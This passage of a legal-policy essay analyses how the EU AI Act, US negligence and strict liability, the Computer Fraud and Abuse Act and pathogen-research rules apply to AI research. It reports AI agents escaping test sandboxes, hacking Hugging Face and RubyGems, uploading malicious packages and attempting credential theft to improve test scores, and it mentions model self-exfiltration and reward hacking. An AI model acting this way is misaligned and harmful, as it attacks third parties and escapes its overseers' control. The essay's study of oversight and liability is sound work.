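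Article 2(8) exempts the development of a model meant for sale, yet the Code asks signatories to assess and reduce systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development, and to continue developing a model only if they find its risks acceptable. LawAI reports that some authors reconcile these rules by saying that a model bound for the EU market must comply from the start, but that the rules can't be enforced until launch. If the company abandoned the model before then, the AI Office might never check whether it had complied.

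A model never meant for sale could come from the same kind of training run, on the same chips, as a commercial model, and differ only in the company's plans for it. Article 2(8) exempts testing before release or use, and since neither may ever happen for this model, the exemption may never end. The Code sets duties about development, but only for models that already fall under the Act. OpenAI's pause on models "intended for deployment" had the same weakness, because it also depended on the company's plans.

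If staff start relying on that model for everyday work, it becomes much like the model that writes the company's code. The coding model is in regular use, so the company can't easily describe it as still under development, and writing software for a business isn't solely scientific research. Neither exemption is likely to apply, which leaves the question of whether the Act covered the model in the first place.

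### The dispute over internal use

Pistillo's best argument that the Act covers models used inside a company has three steps. First, a developer that gives an AI system to its own staff in the EU is supplying it for "own use", which puts it into service. Second, a coding model is nearly always part of a system, because it can do little until somebody gives it tools, files and permissions. Third, under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market when its developer puts a system containing it into service, so the duties for models apply. Kwon and Casper also think the Act would cover most general-purpose models in operational use inside a company this way.

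Pistillo also considers the broader argument that using a model in one's own business counts as placing it on the market. An EU regulation on deforestation treats use in a trader's own business as commercial activity, and the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models list use for "internal processes" as an example of placing a model on the market. He is less sure of this argument because it strains the ordinary meaning of "market" and removes most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

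He adds that excluding internal general-purpose models and the systems built on them would be perverse, because the Act would then cover the weaker, specialised systems that a company used in-house but not the more capable general ones. This is a reasonable argument about the Act's purpose, although legislators may have wanted lighter rules for models.

Supporters of a narrower reading can point to the Act's wording. Article 2(1)(a) omits "putting into service" where it deals with models, and Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before market placement from the definition of a general-purpose model. LawAI, which is more cautious than Pistillo, describes the Act as essentially limited to models on the EU market and calls its application to internal models "less certain". Pistillo accepts that the question is open.

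Defenders of the narrower reading can also object to Pistillo's reliance on Recital 97, because EU courts use recitals to interpret articles but not to override them. He makes this point himself about Recital 109, which seems to offer researchers a wider exemption than Article 2(6) does. A developer could argue that he is using Recital 97 to extend the Act to models that were never on any market. Pistillo would presumably answer that the recital only clarifies what "placed on the market" means.

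The exception in Recital 97 for purely internal processes may be a bigger problem, though Pistillo mentions it only in a footnote. If the coding model maintains the software behind a chatbot that customers pay for, its work is arguably essential to providing a service, so the exception wouldn't apply. But if it only designs experiments for a future model, no customer depends on that work yet, and the developer could call it purely internal. Pistillo and many others worry most about this use, because a model that helps train its successors could speed up AI development beyond human control.

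Pistillo's reading is therefore fairly strong for a system that European staff use to run a commercial service, and much weaker for a research agent in California. Even where he is right, a developer that disagreed would probably disclose little voluntarily. Signatories to the Code write their detailed reports on a model when they place it on the market. Kwon and Casper note that for purely internal systems, the AI Office would mainly see the company's general safety framework and any incident reports.

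### Reasons to exempt research, and the risk of relabelling

There are good reasons to exempt research. The EU's founding treaties commit it to strengthening science and letting researchers and knowledge move freely. An accident in a well-controlled experiment should also do less damage than one in a product with millions of users. And rules written for commercial models would make little sense for some experiments. OpenAI, for example, trained small models similar to GPT-2, a largely outdated design, and forced most of their weights to zero so that researchers could follow the calculations inside. A full assessment of catastrophic risk would add nothing for such models. Safety researchers also need to build faulty models, and a heavy approval process might lead them to build fewer.

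A company might describe commercial work as science to qualify for the exemption. The "sole purpose" requirement rules out the simplest cases, such as a model that helps scientists and also writes billing software. An agent that does only AI research is a harder case, because its maker could say that research is its sole purpose. OpenAI has said it wants to build a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Pistillo would reply that Recital 25 treats "product-oriented" research separately, so an agent built to improve the next commercial model is not exempt. But the Act doesn't define scientific or product-oriented research.

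Pistillo compares the AI Act with REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals, which also distinguishes scientific from product-oriented research. REACH defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research includes developing a product or scaling up its manufacture. Pistillo suggests that courts could likewise consider the scale and purpose of AI research. Work on model organisms would count as scientific, as would studying a model's internal workings. Product-oriented research would include making more efficient use of the company's chips and using reinforcement learning to fix vulnerabilities in its current systems.

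Scale is an unreliable guide, as he concedes, because some pure science is very large. About 3,000 people signed the paper in which one team at CERN's Large Hadron Collider announced the Higgs boson. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also takes a much broader view of scientific research, counting "technological development" and privately funded work, with no limit on size. A developer seeking an exemption would prefer this approach. Purpose is also hard to use as a test, because a new learning method may begin as theory and later become the basis of every model a company sells.

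Pistillo's distinction also has a strange effect on safety work. Anthropic's repairs to the faulty environments in which its commercial models trained would probably count as product-oriented, because they improved a product. But the model it deliberately trained to cheat in such environments would probably be exempt, because that work was much closer to pure science. This makes sense if the aim is to protect customers, but less sense if the danger is that a model will escape from the laboratory.

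The most useful idea in REACH may be its requirement for controlled conditions, which the European Chemicals Agency explains as having procedures that minimise or control people's exposure to the substance. An equivalent rule for AI would exempt an experiment only if the developer had isolated the model properly. Isolation is easier to inspect than the purpose of the work. Article 2(6) contains no such condition, though a court could conceivably read one into it.

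### Why the Hugging Face breach was probably reportable

Article 55 requires companies to report serious incidents involving their systemic-risk models "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. DLA Piper (2025) notes that companies have widely criticised the vagueness of these terms.

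Harm to property is the only kind of harm that plausibly fits the breach, and LawAI thinks "property" here means physical objects. The Commission's draft guidance on a related duty for high-risk AI systems also seems to refer to physical damage, because it treats the permanence of the damage as relevant (Taylor Wessing, 2025). The agents broke into computer systems without physically damaging anything, so on a literal reading OpenAI had nothing to report.

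The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models avoid this result by counting "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as serious incidents. Although this wording could cover only attacks on the model, the examples include "(self-)exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment, so LawAI infers that it also covers attacks by the model. The Code similarly requires a report if a model's involvement led, directly or indirectly, to a serious cybersecurity breach. Neither document binds a court, but both carry weight because only the Commission enforces these rules.

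OpenAI could still have argued that the model mainly responsible was an internal one, outside the Act. But the incident probably fell within the Act because GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public, also contributed, and an indirect contribution is enough. LawAI argues that the report then had to cover the internal model too, since an account that left out the model mainly responsible would hardly contain the "relevant information" that Article 55 requires. The timing raises some doubt, because OpenAI released Sol only after the incident had begun.

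If OpenAI had run the same test with the internal model alone, Hugging Face would have suffered just as much, but LawAI believes that this model could not have triggered the duty by itself. Kwon and Casper, by contrast, expect the Code's reporting rules to apply even if a company never releases the model. Those rules could apply only if the model came under the Act in some other way, such as through Pistillo's argument about internal use. That argument might not help here, because Pistillo accepts that Article 2(8) exempts testing before internal deployment. OpenAI would have had a duty to report only if its staff were already using the model for real work, or if the test became a test in real-world conditions when the agents reached the internet.

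Once the duty applies, the Code requires much more than the "short and plain statement" that California requires. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The report, which is not an admission of wrongdoing, must describe the harm, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence and the company's response. The company must then send updates every four weeks and, within 60 days of resolving the incident, a final report analysing its causes.

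### The RubyGems incident

On 11 May, two months before the breach, OpenAI's agents uploaded hundreds of malicious packages to RubyGems, a public registry from which programmers download Ruby code, according to Bueno Rebolledo, Thomas and Dey in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*. The independent researchers who revealed this in September said the agents had also tried to steal users' credentials through a previously unknown flaw, but they could not tell whether the attempt succeeded. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* reports that RubyGems stopped accepting new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 files.

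OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used the site, but said they did so to reach the internet for "benign tasks". It said it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal incident report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). OpenAI had also not reported an incident in which its agents turned a German-language website into a message board. Euractiv suggests that the company may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly.

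That is plausible, but other explanations are possible. Anyone can contribute packages to a public registry, so OpenAI might argue that the uploads abused the site but did not breach its security. The researchers attributed the uploads to "internal OpenAI agents", and if no released model took part, OpenAI could also say that the Act didn't apply. The company may also not have understood what its agents had done until outsiders told it. The reporting duty was already in force in May, though the Commission could not yet enforce it.

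LawAI suggests that the AI Office reduce this uncertainty by amending its guidelines to confirm that attacks by models count and to clarify when near misses do. LawAI would also extend reporting to internal models whose actions have a substantial effect in the EU, but doubts that the present text allows this. Another suggestion is to shield companies from penalties when they report, as aviation regulators do, so that they have less reason to interpret the reporting duty narrowly.

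### What the Commission has done since August

Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about the summer's hacking incidents before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. By mid-October the Commission considered these voluntary accounts insufficient. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office demanded more information about security, outside evaluations and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The office had not found an infringement or imposed a penalty at that point.

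Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these tests, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. A Commission official told Euronews that the Act could apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. This position is attractive because it depends on what the model did rather than on the developer's sales plans, but Article 2(1) contains no general rule about effects. The nearest provision concerns systems whose output is used in the EU, and it is hard to say that the victim of an attack "uses" the system's output. The Commission might do better to argue that an escaped model is no longer in the kind of test that Article 2(8) exempts.

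The European Commission's later guidance, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, interprets the Code's rules on who inside a company must manage risk. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories, where they could at least find out which unreleased models exist. Martino Lena supports better access but thinks it isn't enough, because companies would still decide what counts as safe and when to stop testing. She wants a public classification of these choices so that the AI Office can compare companies' decisions.

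## Liability for harm done during research

If an escaped agent attacks a company, the company can sue the developer, whether or not the model was on the EU market or took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Liability law has no threshold for size or computing power, so in principle it covers every laboratory. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, expects tort law to be the main law governing both the development and the release of the most versatile models until regulation becomes stronger. But a claimant has to prove every element of a claim, and some claims require that somebody sold a product or meant to break the law.

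Three hypothetical cases show where the claims fail. In the first, an agent escapes while a developer is testing its hacking ability, gets into a parcel company's computers and wipes files, which costs the parcel company $4 million. In the second, a thief copies an unreleased model from a developer's servers. Months later a gang uses it to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. In the third, a developer trains a model that can help design a dangerous virus, but the model never leaves the company and nobody is hurt.

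Four kinds of American claim might apply. The last is under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking.

| Claim against the developer | Agent wipes a company's files | Stolen model used in a fatal crime | Dangerous ability, nobody hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Survives if the files count as property | Survives if the family can trace the attack to the model | Fails: no harm |
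| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | Doubtful: the harm must be physical, and care might have prevented it | Doubtful: the crime may be too remote | Fails: no harm |
| Product liability | Fails: no sale | Fails: no sale, and perhaps no defect | Fails: no sale and no harm |
| CFAA | Probably fails: no intent | Fails, though the thief is liable | Fails: no break-in |

### Negligence

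A claimant in negligence must show that the developer owed a duty of care, breached it, and so caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. The developer need not have sold anything, so negligence applies to a test as readily as to a product.

The parcel company could probably show that the developer was careless. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* points out that the claimant has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and that under current law not building the system doesn't count. Obvious precautions against a test agent escaping include cutting the test machines off from the internet. The claim would be much harder if the developer had done that properly and the agent had still got out through a flaw nobody knew about. But after the incidents of 2026, a developer could hardly say that an escape was unforeseeable.

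The company's loss is harder to recover. American courts generally don't award compensation in negligence for purely financial loss, meaning loss that doesn't result from injury to a person or damage to property. In 2019 the California Supreme Court applied this rule to reject claims by local businesses that lost customers when residents moved out during a nearly four-month gas leak near Los Angeles. Courts disagree about whether data is property. If a court treated the wiped files as property, the parcel company could recover the cost of restoring them and the sales it lost in the meantime. If the agent had only read the files, the company's bill for investigators would probably be a purely financial loss, and the claim might fail entirely.

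The hospital patient's family has no such difficulty, because the law compensates for death. Their problem is proving that the developer's poor security led to the attack and so to the death. The developer would say that the criminals caused the death.

California's courts have faced a similar question about vehicles. In 1954 the state's supreme court held that a driver who leaves the key in a car generally owes no duty to people whom a thief then hits. A year later it held that the owner of an unlocked bulldozer did owe such a duty. Some young men had started the machine, couldn't stop it and abandoned it while it was moving. The court thought bulldozers were unusually tempting to intruders and unusually dangerous in their hands. A model that is good at hacking seems closer to the bulldozer, since the danger of theft is one of the main reasons for guarding it.

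The family would still need evidence that the gang had used this particular model and that it had made a difference. The developer could reply that the gang would have managed just as well with a model anyone can download. As at Pirbright, the case might fail because nobody could trace the source.

The third accident produces no negligence claim because it harmed no one. A court won't award damages just because a developer has made the world more dangerous.

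### Abnormally dangerous activities

American courts impose strict liability for a few activities, such as blasting. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, requires that the activity create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everybody takes reasonable care, and that it not be in common use. California's courts use an older list of six factors, which largely overlaps with these two conditions.

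Weil thinks courts could apply this doctrine to training and deploying AI systems with unpredictable and uncontrollable properties. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* urged the same approach after the OpenAI break-ins. The doctrine would help claimants who cannot identify a precaution that the defendant failed to take. They would still have to show causation and, at least under the *Restatement*, physical harm, so the parcel company might be no better off.

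A developer's defences to negligence and strict liability would tend to undermine each other. Its best argument against negligence is that no reasonable precaution would have stopped the agent. But if that is true of hacking tests in general, it helps to show that they are abnormally dangerous. Against strict liability, the developer would prefer to argue that properly isolated tests are safe, but the claimant could then ask why it didn't isolate this one.

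The doctrine is a kind of activity-based rule, except that a judge decides after the accident which activity counts as dangerous. "Training AI" would be far too broad a category, because it includes a student training a spam filter. "Testing an agent's ability to hack with its safeguards removed" is much better, but it would not cover the long-horizon model that escaped its sandbox during a speed contest.

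An Alaskan case from 1978 would help the patient's family. Thieves broke into a store of explosives and blew it up to hide the theft, damaging buildings some distance away. The state's supreme court held the owners strictly liable, even though the thieves had set off the explosion. But those explosives went off where the owners kept them. A court could easily think that a crime committed elsewhere, months after a theft, was too remote from the activity of training a model.

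### Products that nobody has sold

American product liability applies to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute a defective product. In a complaint against OpenAI published by the Tech Justice Law Project (2025), the "defective product" is ChatGPT-4o, and the plaintiff subscribed to ChatGPT Plus. None of the three accidents involves anything comparable. The parcel company was never a customer, and a developer doesn't distribute a model by failing to prevent its theft. The stolen model also may not have been defective, since it did what the gang wanted.

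The EU's new rules are somewhat broader. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said after 9 December, as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024) records, but a correction in May 2026 made the date one day earlier. Without the correction, neither set of rules would have covered a product launched on 9 December, because the old rules apply only to products from before that day.

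DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that Article 4 expressly includes software as a product and that Recital 13 treats AI developers as manufacturers. A claimant has to show only that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that this caused the damage, not that the manufacturer was careless.

Under Article 5, only human beings have a right to compensation, although others may sue on their behalf or take over their claims. Article 6 limits compensable damage to death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and covers only data "not used for professional purposes". The parcel company therefore has no claim. A self-employed courier whose laptop the agent had ruined could claim for the laptop if he also used it at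 home. He could claim for the loss of his holiday photographs, but not of his delivery records.

Article 11 then gives the manufacturer a defence if it can prove that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. This protects a model that has only been in training. It may not protect a model that staff already rely on, because Article 4 defines "putting into service" as the first use of an unmarketed product in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. A company that develops a product for its own use also counts as a manufacturer. A developer whose Paris engineers used an unreleased coding agent every day would probably lose the defence, while one that used the agent only in California would keep it. It is less clear whether a test in Paris counts as "use".

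This could matter to the patient's family if the hospital were in the EU. If the developer had put the model into use in Paris before the theft, it couldn't claim that the model was never in service. It also couldn't reduce what it owed by blaming the gang, because Article 13 rules that out. The family would still have to show that the model was defective, and the more obvious fault was in the security of the servers. Article 10 lets a court presume a defect where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but only if the claimant shows that a defect is likely. A developer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law removes that defence.

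Businesses in the EU must rely on national law, which usually requires proof of fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier for companies as well as individuals. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what an AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. The parcel company would have been much more likely to benefit from that proposal than from the directive the EU adopted.

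### Who intended the break-in?

The main offences in the CFAA, which dates from 1986, involve intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and thereby obtaining information or causing damage. Above the Law, a legal news site, points out that the prosecution doesn't have to prove malice or a wish to profit. An AI agent that breaks into a computer only to improve its test score would satisfy every element of the offence if it were a person.

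At a Senate hearing in September, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm said that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on the Hugging Face breach, they would read like an indictment containing a confession. But an agent can't be a defendant, so prosecutors need a person or a company with the required state of mind. Under Justice Department policy, they must be ready to prove that the defendant "was aware of the facts that made the defendant's access ..." (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, who used to head the department's cybersecurity unit, said he would not look to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in its present form for these cases.

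Techdirt, a technology news site, reported in early August that the federal appeals court for the western states had held that a person, not an AI agent, "accesses" a computer under the CFAA. It can be hard to say which person. In the parcel company's case, the obvious candidate is the engineer who started the test, but the engineer intended the agent to break into only a practice target inside the sandbox.

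Two arguments might overcome this problem. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, thinks that after several such incidents a developer can no longer say it didn't know what its agents might do. This is a good argument that the developer knew the risk, but the test in the statute is whether the access itself was intentional. A developer can know that an agent sometimes escapes without intending it to enter a parcel company's computers.

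The other argument comes from the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026), which cites a provision on anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". The firm suggests that running a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and some route to the internet could be reckless. That may well be right, but recklessness in this provision applies only to the damage, and the access must still be intentional, so the argument doesn't remove the main obstacle. Ballard Spahr notes that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system is the intruder.

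Private claims face the same obstacle. Section 1030(g) of the CFAA lets victims sue for damage or loss only if there has been a violation, which requires intent. The section also bars suits for the negligent design of software. These limits matter to the parcel company because "loss" under the CFAA includes the cost of investigating and responding to an intrusion. Negligence law may not compensate for those costs, even though its standard of fault fits the accident.

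In the second accident, the thief who broke into the developer's servers and the members of the gang are ordinary criminals under the CFAA. An executive order of June 2026 directs federal prosecutors to prioritise people who use AI to break into computers, according to Mondaq's *AI Authentication Management*. The developer is a victim and could sue the thief, and its weak security is not an offence under the CFAA. The developer of the virus-design model commits no offence under the CFAA either, because nobody broke into anything in that case.

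Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, still thinks prosecutors should test the existing law. According to LawAI's summary of the article, there is a reasonable argument for applying the CFAA to these incidents, but courts would have to settle hard questions about intent and corporate responsibility. Sokhansanj also wants Congress to extend the CFAA to developers and deployers who recklessly cause unauthorised access through AI agents. This extension would fit the first accident well and would apply whether or not the developer had released the agent. Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators".

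Some state legislators would turn Ohm's comparison into law. Weil and Andrew Macurdy, a New Jersey assemblyman, describe several bills in an article that LawAI republished. Macurdy's own bill would let the state's attorney general seek penalties and damages whenever a developer's system engages in criminal conduct. Bills in New York and Rhode Island, which Weil helped design, cover conduct by an AI system that would be a crime or a tort if a human did it. If no user or intermediary intended the conduct or was careless, the developer would be liable however careful it had been. As described, these bills would cover the parcel company but would probably not help the patient's family, because the gang intended the harm.

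### The lawsuits of 2026

The incidents had led to an inquiry by California's attorney general, but no prosecutor had brought criminal charges over them by 13 October, according to Mills. On 29 September a non-profit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) filed a civil suit against OpenAI in a California court over the Hugging Face breach.

In *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, Lotz (2026) reports that LASST wants an injunction against unauthorised access and against unfair practices that threaten serious harm to the public. LASST isn't asking for damages. It relies on California's computer-crime statute, which applies to someone who "knowingly" accesses a computer without permission. LASST says the agents did so, and that OpenAI's staff caused it with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness". It bases this partly on OpenAI's decisions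 to disable the agents' hacking safeguards and to give them tasks they couldn't solve as intended.

Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* reports that Hugging Face, which suffered the attack, worked with OpenAI afterwards and has not joined the suit. LASST is therefore suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. LASST says it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public about the breach, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. In 2023 the California Supreme Court allowed a doctors' association to sue an insurer on a similar basis, because the association's staff had spent time responding to the insurer's policy. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

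A California law in force since January 2026 will prevent OpenAI from arguing that it isn't responsible because the AI acted on its own. The law covers those who develop or use AI as well as those who sell it, so it applies before release. It only removes that defence, so LASST still has to prove knowledge, and anyone suing for negligence still has to prove carelessness, causation and loss.

Suits like this also depend on somebody noticing the intrusion. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) reports that two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not detected it. They could not have sued if Anthropic had kept quiet. Tech Policy Press, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was behind the Hugging Face breach.

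### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

A developer could easily pay the parcel company's $4 million, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it a good reason to prevent that sort of accident. The threat is much weaker for disasters that would cost more than the developer owns.

Suppose a research project has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected cost to society is:

0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

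If the developer is worth $100 billion, it can't lose more than that, however much harm it does. Its own expected cost is:

0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million

The developer therefore has a financial reason to spend up to $100 million on removing the risk, although society would benefit from spending up to $1 billion. If a precaution that removes the risk costs $300 million, society gains $700 million from it but the developer loses $200 million. Strict liability doesn't change this, because the developer's wealth limits what it can pay, whatever the standard of care. Problems of proof weaken the incentive further. If the victims had only an even chance of tracing the harm to the developer, the developer's expected cost would fall to $50 million.

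Weil's proposed remedy is punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. Since nobody can collect the full amount after a catastrophe, the court would collect it after smaller accidents that could have been catastrophes. In the example, the developer doesn't bear $900 million of the expected cost. Suppose the same project also has a 2% chance of a minor accident of the parcel company's kind. To make up the difference, the court would have to award:

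$900 million ÷ 0.02 = $45 billion

This developer could pay that award, but it would be more than 11,000 times the parcel company's actual loss. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that punitive damages of more than about nine times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. Most states also allow punitive damages only for something like malice or conscious disregard of safety, and they would have to drop that condition under Weil's proposal. The court would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened. The judge in the MetLife case faulted regulators for failing to make that kind of estimate.

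Awards of this size would also give companies a strong reason to hide minor accidents. Anthropic searched its own records, found its three intrusions and published them. It might have searched less eagerly if each one could have cost it $45 billion. Punitive damages would work better if companies also had a duty to report accidents and an outsider had access to their records.

### The case for relying on liability

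Despite these gaps, liability has advantages for dual-use research. Liability for negligence doesn't depend on a list of dangerous experiments, so it would cover the speed contest from which OpenAI's model escaped, which nobody would have thought to list. It also leaves the choice of precautions to the people who understand the work. If a developer thinks better monitoring would prevent more accidents than stricter isolation, it can spend its money on monitoring.

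*AI Governance Under Political Constraints*, an article whose abstract LawAI has published, adds a political argument for liability. Legislators disagree deeply about how dangerous AI is, and they would have to agree before they could create a licensing scheme. Liability doesn't require that agreement, because damages depend on the harm that actually occurs. The article also argues that an industry will find it harder to capture the courts than a regulator that relies on its expertise. The argument about agreement seems right about licensing, but it applies less well to punitive damages for near misses, which do depend on a disputed forecast.

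Liability also covers the small firms that fall below the thresholds. The start-up with 30 staff and a dangerous biology model was outside SB 53, SB 1047 and the $1 billion spending trigger, but it owes the same duty of care as OpenAI. It is also the developer least able to pay. If it had $20 million in assets and its model helped to cause $1 billion of harm, the victims could recover at most 2% of their losses from it. A legislature could require such firms to carry insurance, but it would then have to decide which firms to include, which is the same problem of scope.

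Dean Ball, who wrote the proposal for company-based regulation with Ramakrishnan, is sceptical of tort law, partly because judges and juries decide case by case, after the event, what a developer should have done. The developer therefore can't be sure of the standard when it acts. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier AI* (2025), he proposed that private bodies authorised by the government should certify developers, who would then be protected from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models. That protection would make little difference during research, when a model has no customers yet.

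Developers have some guidance despite the uncertainty. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 primer by Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, says they can reduce their exposure by following the industry's leading safety practices. The incidents of 2026 have made some of those practices fairly clear. A developer that now tested a hacking agent without checking for a route to the internet would struggle to persuade a jury that it had acted reasonably.

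None of this helps with the virus-design model. Its developer may have been reckless in giving the model this ability and may be storing it on a poorly guarded server, but no one has been injured, so no one can claim damages. A court might conceivably grant an injunction. Florida's attorney general asked for one in September to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further. But someone outside the developer's company would first have to know that the virus-design model existed.

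## United States oversight of dangerous pathogen experiments

People can sue over a virus-design model only after it has hurt someone, so a government that wants to prevent the harm has to act earlier. In biology, the United States has tried to do this by specifying which experiments are dangerous. Many of them are gain-of-function research, which gives a microbe a new or stronger property, such as the ability to spread more easily. The set of covered experiments has changed several times since 2012, and the current policy dates from July 2026.

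These rules regulate the activity, but they usually apply only where federal money is involved, because the government imposes them as conditions of funding. The main penalty is losing that money.

### The bird flu experiments of 2011

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu viruses that could pass through the air between ferrets. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it has killed about half of those known to have caught it. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, funded both projects.

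The public argument began only when the teams wanted to publish. In December 2011 a federal advisory board recommended that the journals omit the details that would let others repeat the work. Flu researchers around the world then agreed to pause such experiments. In March 2012 the board considered revised versions of both papers and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full that year. The Dutch government had required Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent his paper abroad, thereby regulating the information instead of the experiment.

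Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute that funded the work, argued that a pandemic was more likely to arise in nature and that scientists needed to stay ahead of it. Wain-Hobson, in *The Fauci factor*, objects that nobody had weighed the risks against the benefits before the experiments began, and that such work could not predict the next pandemic, which was caused by a coronavirus. He writes for a group that campaigns against this research, and one failed prediction doesn't prove that the work was useless. But his point about timing is a good one, because by the time the board saw the papers, the viruses existed and the government could influence only who learned how to make them.

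### Fifteen agents and seven kinds of experiment

The government issued its first general policy on 29 March 2012, while the board was still meeting. Federal agencies had to check the research they funded against two lists. The first list covered 15 agents and toxins, including H5N1, Ebola virus, the smallpox viruses and the foot-and-mouth virus that escaped at Pirbright. The second covered seven kinds of experiment, such as making an agent more harmful, helping it resist treatment, or changing which species it can infect.

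A project that matched both lists counted as "dual use research of concern" only if the agency also judged that someone could directly misuse the results to cause serious and widespread harm. The agency and the researchers could then agree on a plan to reduce the risk. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2012), the government could classify the research or end its funding if milder measures were inadequate.

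In February 2013 officials added a special review for H5N1 proposals and published a draft of new duties for universities. Malakoff and Enserink (2013) reported in *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science* that these rules responded directly to the controversy, though some advocates of tougher oversight remained unhappy. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the flu researchers had ended their voluntary halt the month before.

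The final policy for institutions appeared in September 2014 and took effect a year later. The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released* reports that federally funded scientists working with any of the 15 agents had to alert their institutions to potential dual-use concerns. An institutional committee then decided whether the project qualified and worked out a plan with the funding agency. The policy moved the first decision from officials to the scientists and their employers, who know the work best but also have the most to gain from continuing it.

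### The 2014 pause and the 2017 framework

Three weeks later, on 17 October 2014, the government stopped new funding for some of this research. Dozens of workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had possibly been exposed to live anthrax that summer, and forgotten vials of smallpox had turned up on the NIH campus. The pause covered projects that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful to mammals or more transmissible between them through the air. The government also asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily.

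An agency could make an exception for work urgently needed to protect public health or national security. When the pause ended in December 2017, the NIH director, Francis Collins, said that the pause had halted 21 projects and that NIH had since let 10 of them continue. Five of the 10 concerned flu and five concerned MERS. NIH's decision to let nearly half the projects continue suggests that the definition was too broad, although the exceptions also prevented some of the damage.

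The framework that replaced the pause applied to "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens" instead of the list of viruses. A potential pandemic pathogen is one that would probably spread widely and uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness or death. It counts as enhanced if somebody has increased its transmissibility or virulence. The framework excluded viruses found in nature, and generally excluded disease surveillance and vaccine development.

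NIH staff had to identify proposals that met this definition and refer them to a committee at the Department of Health and Human Services. The committee considered whether the science was sound, whether a safer method could answer the same question, and whether the benefits justified the risk. In an article summarised by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Lynn Klotz and Greg Koblentz wrote that these principles were reasonable but the review process could be stronger.

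By 2022 the committee had reviewed only three projects. The low number might mean that few scientists proposed such work, or that NIH staff were interpreting the definition narrowly. Outsiders couldn't easily tell which, because they didn't see the proposals NIH decided not to refer. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the department for not explaining what it meant by research "reasonably anticipated" to create such a pathogen.

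### The 2024 policy and the order that stopped it

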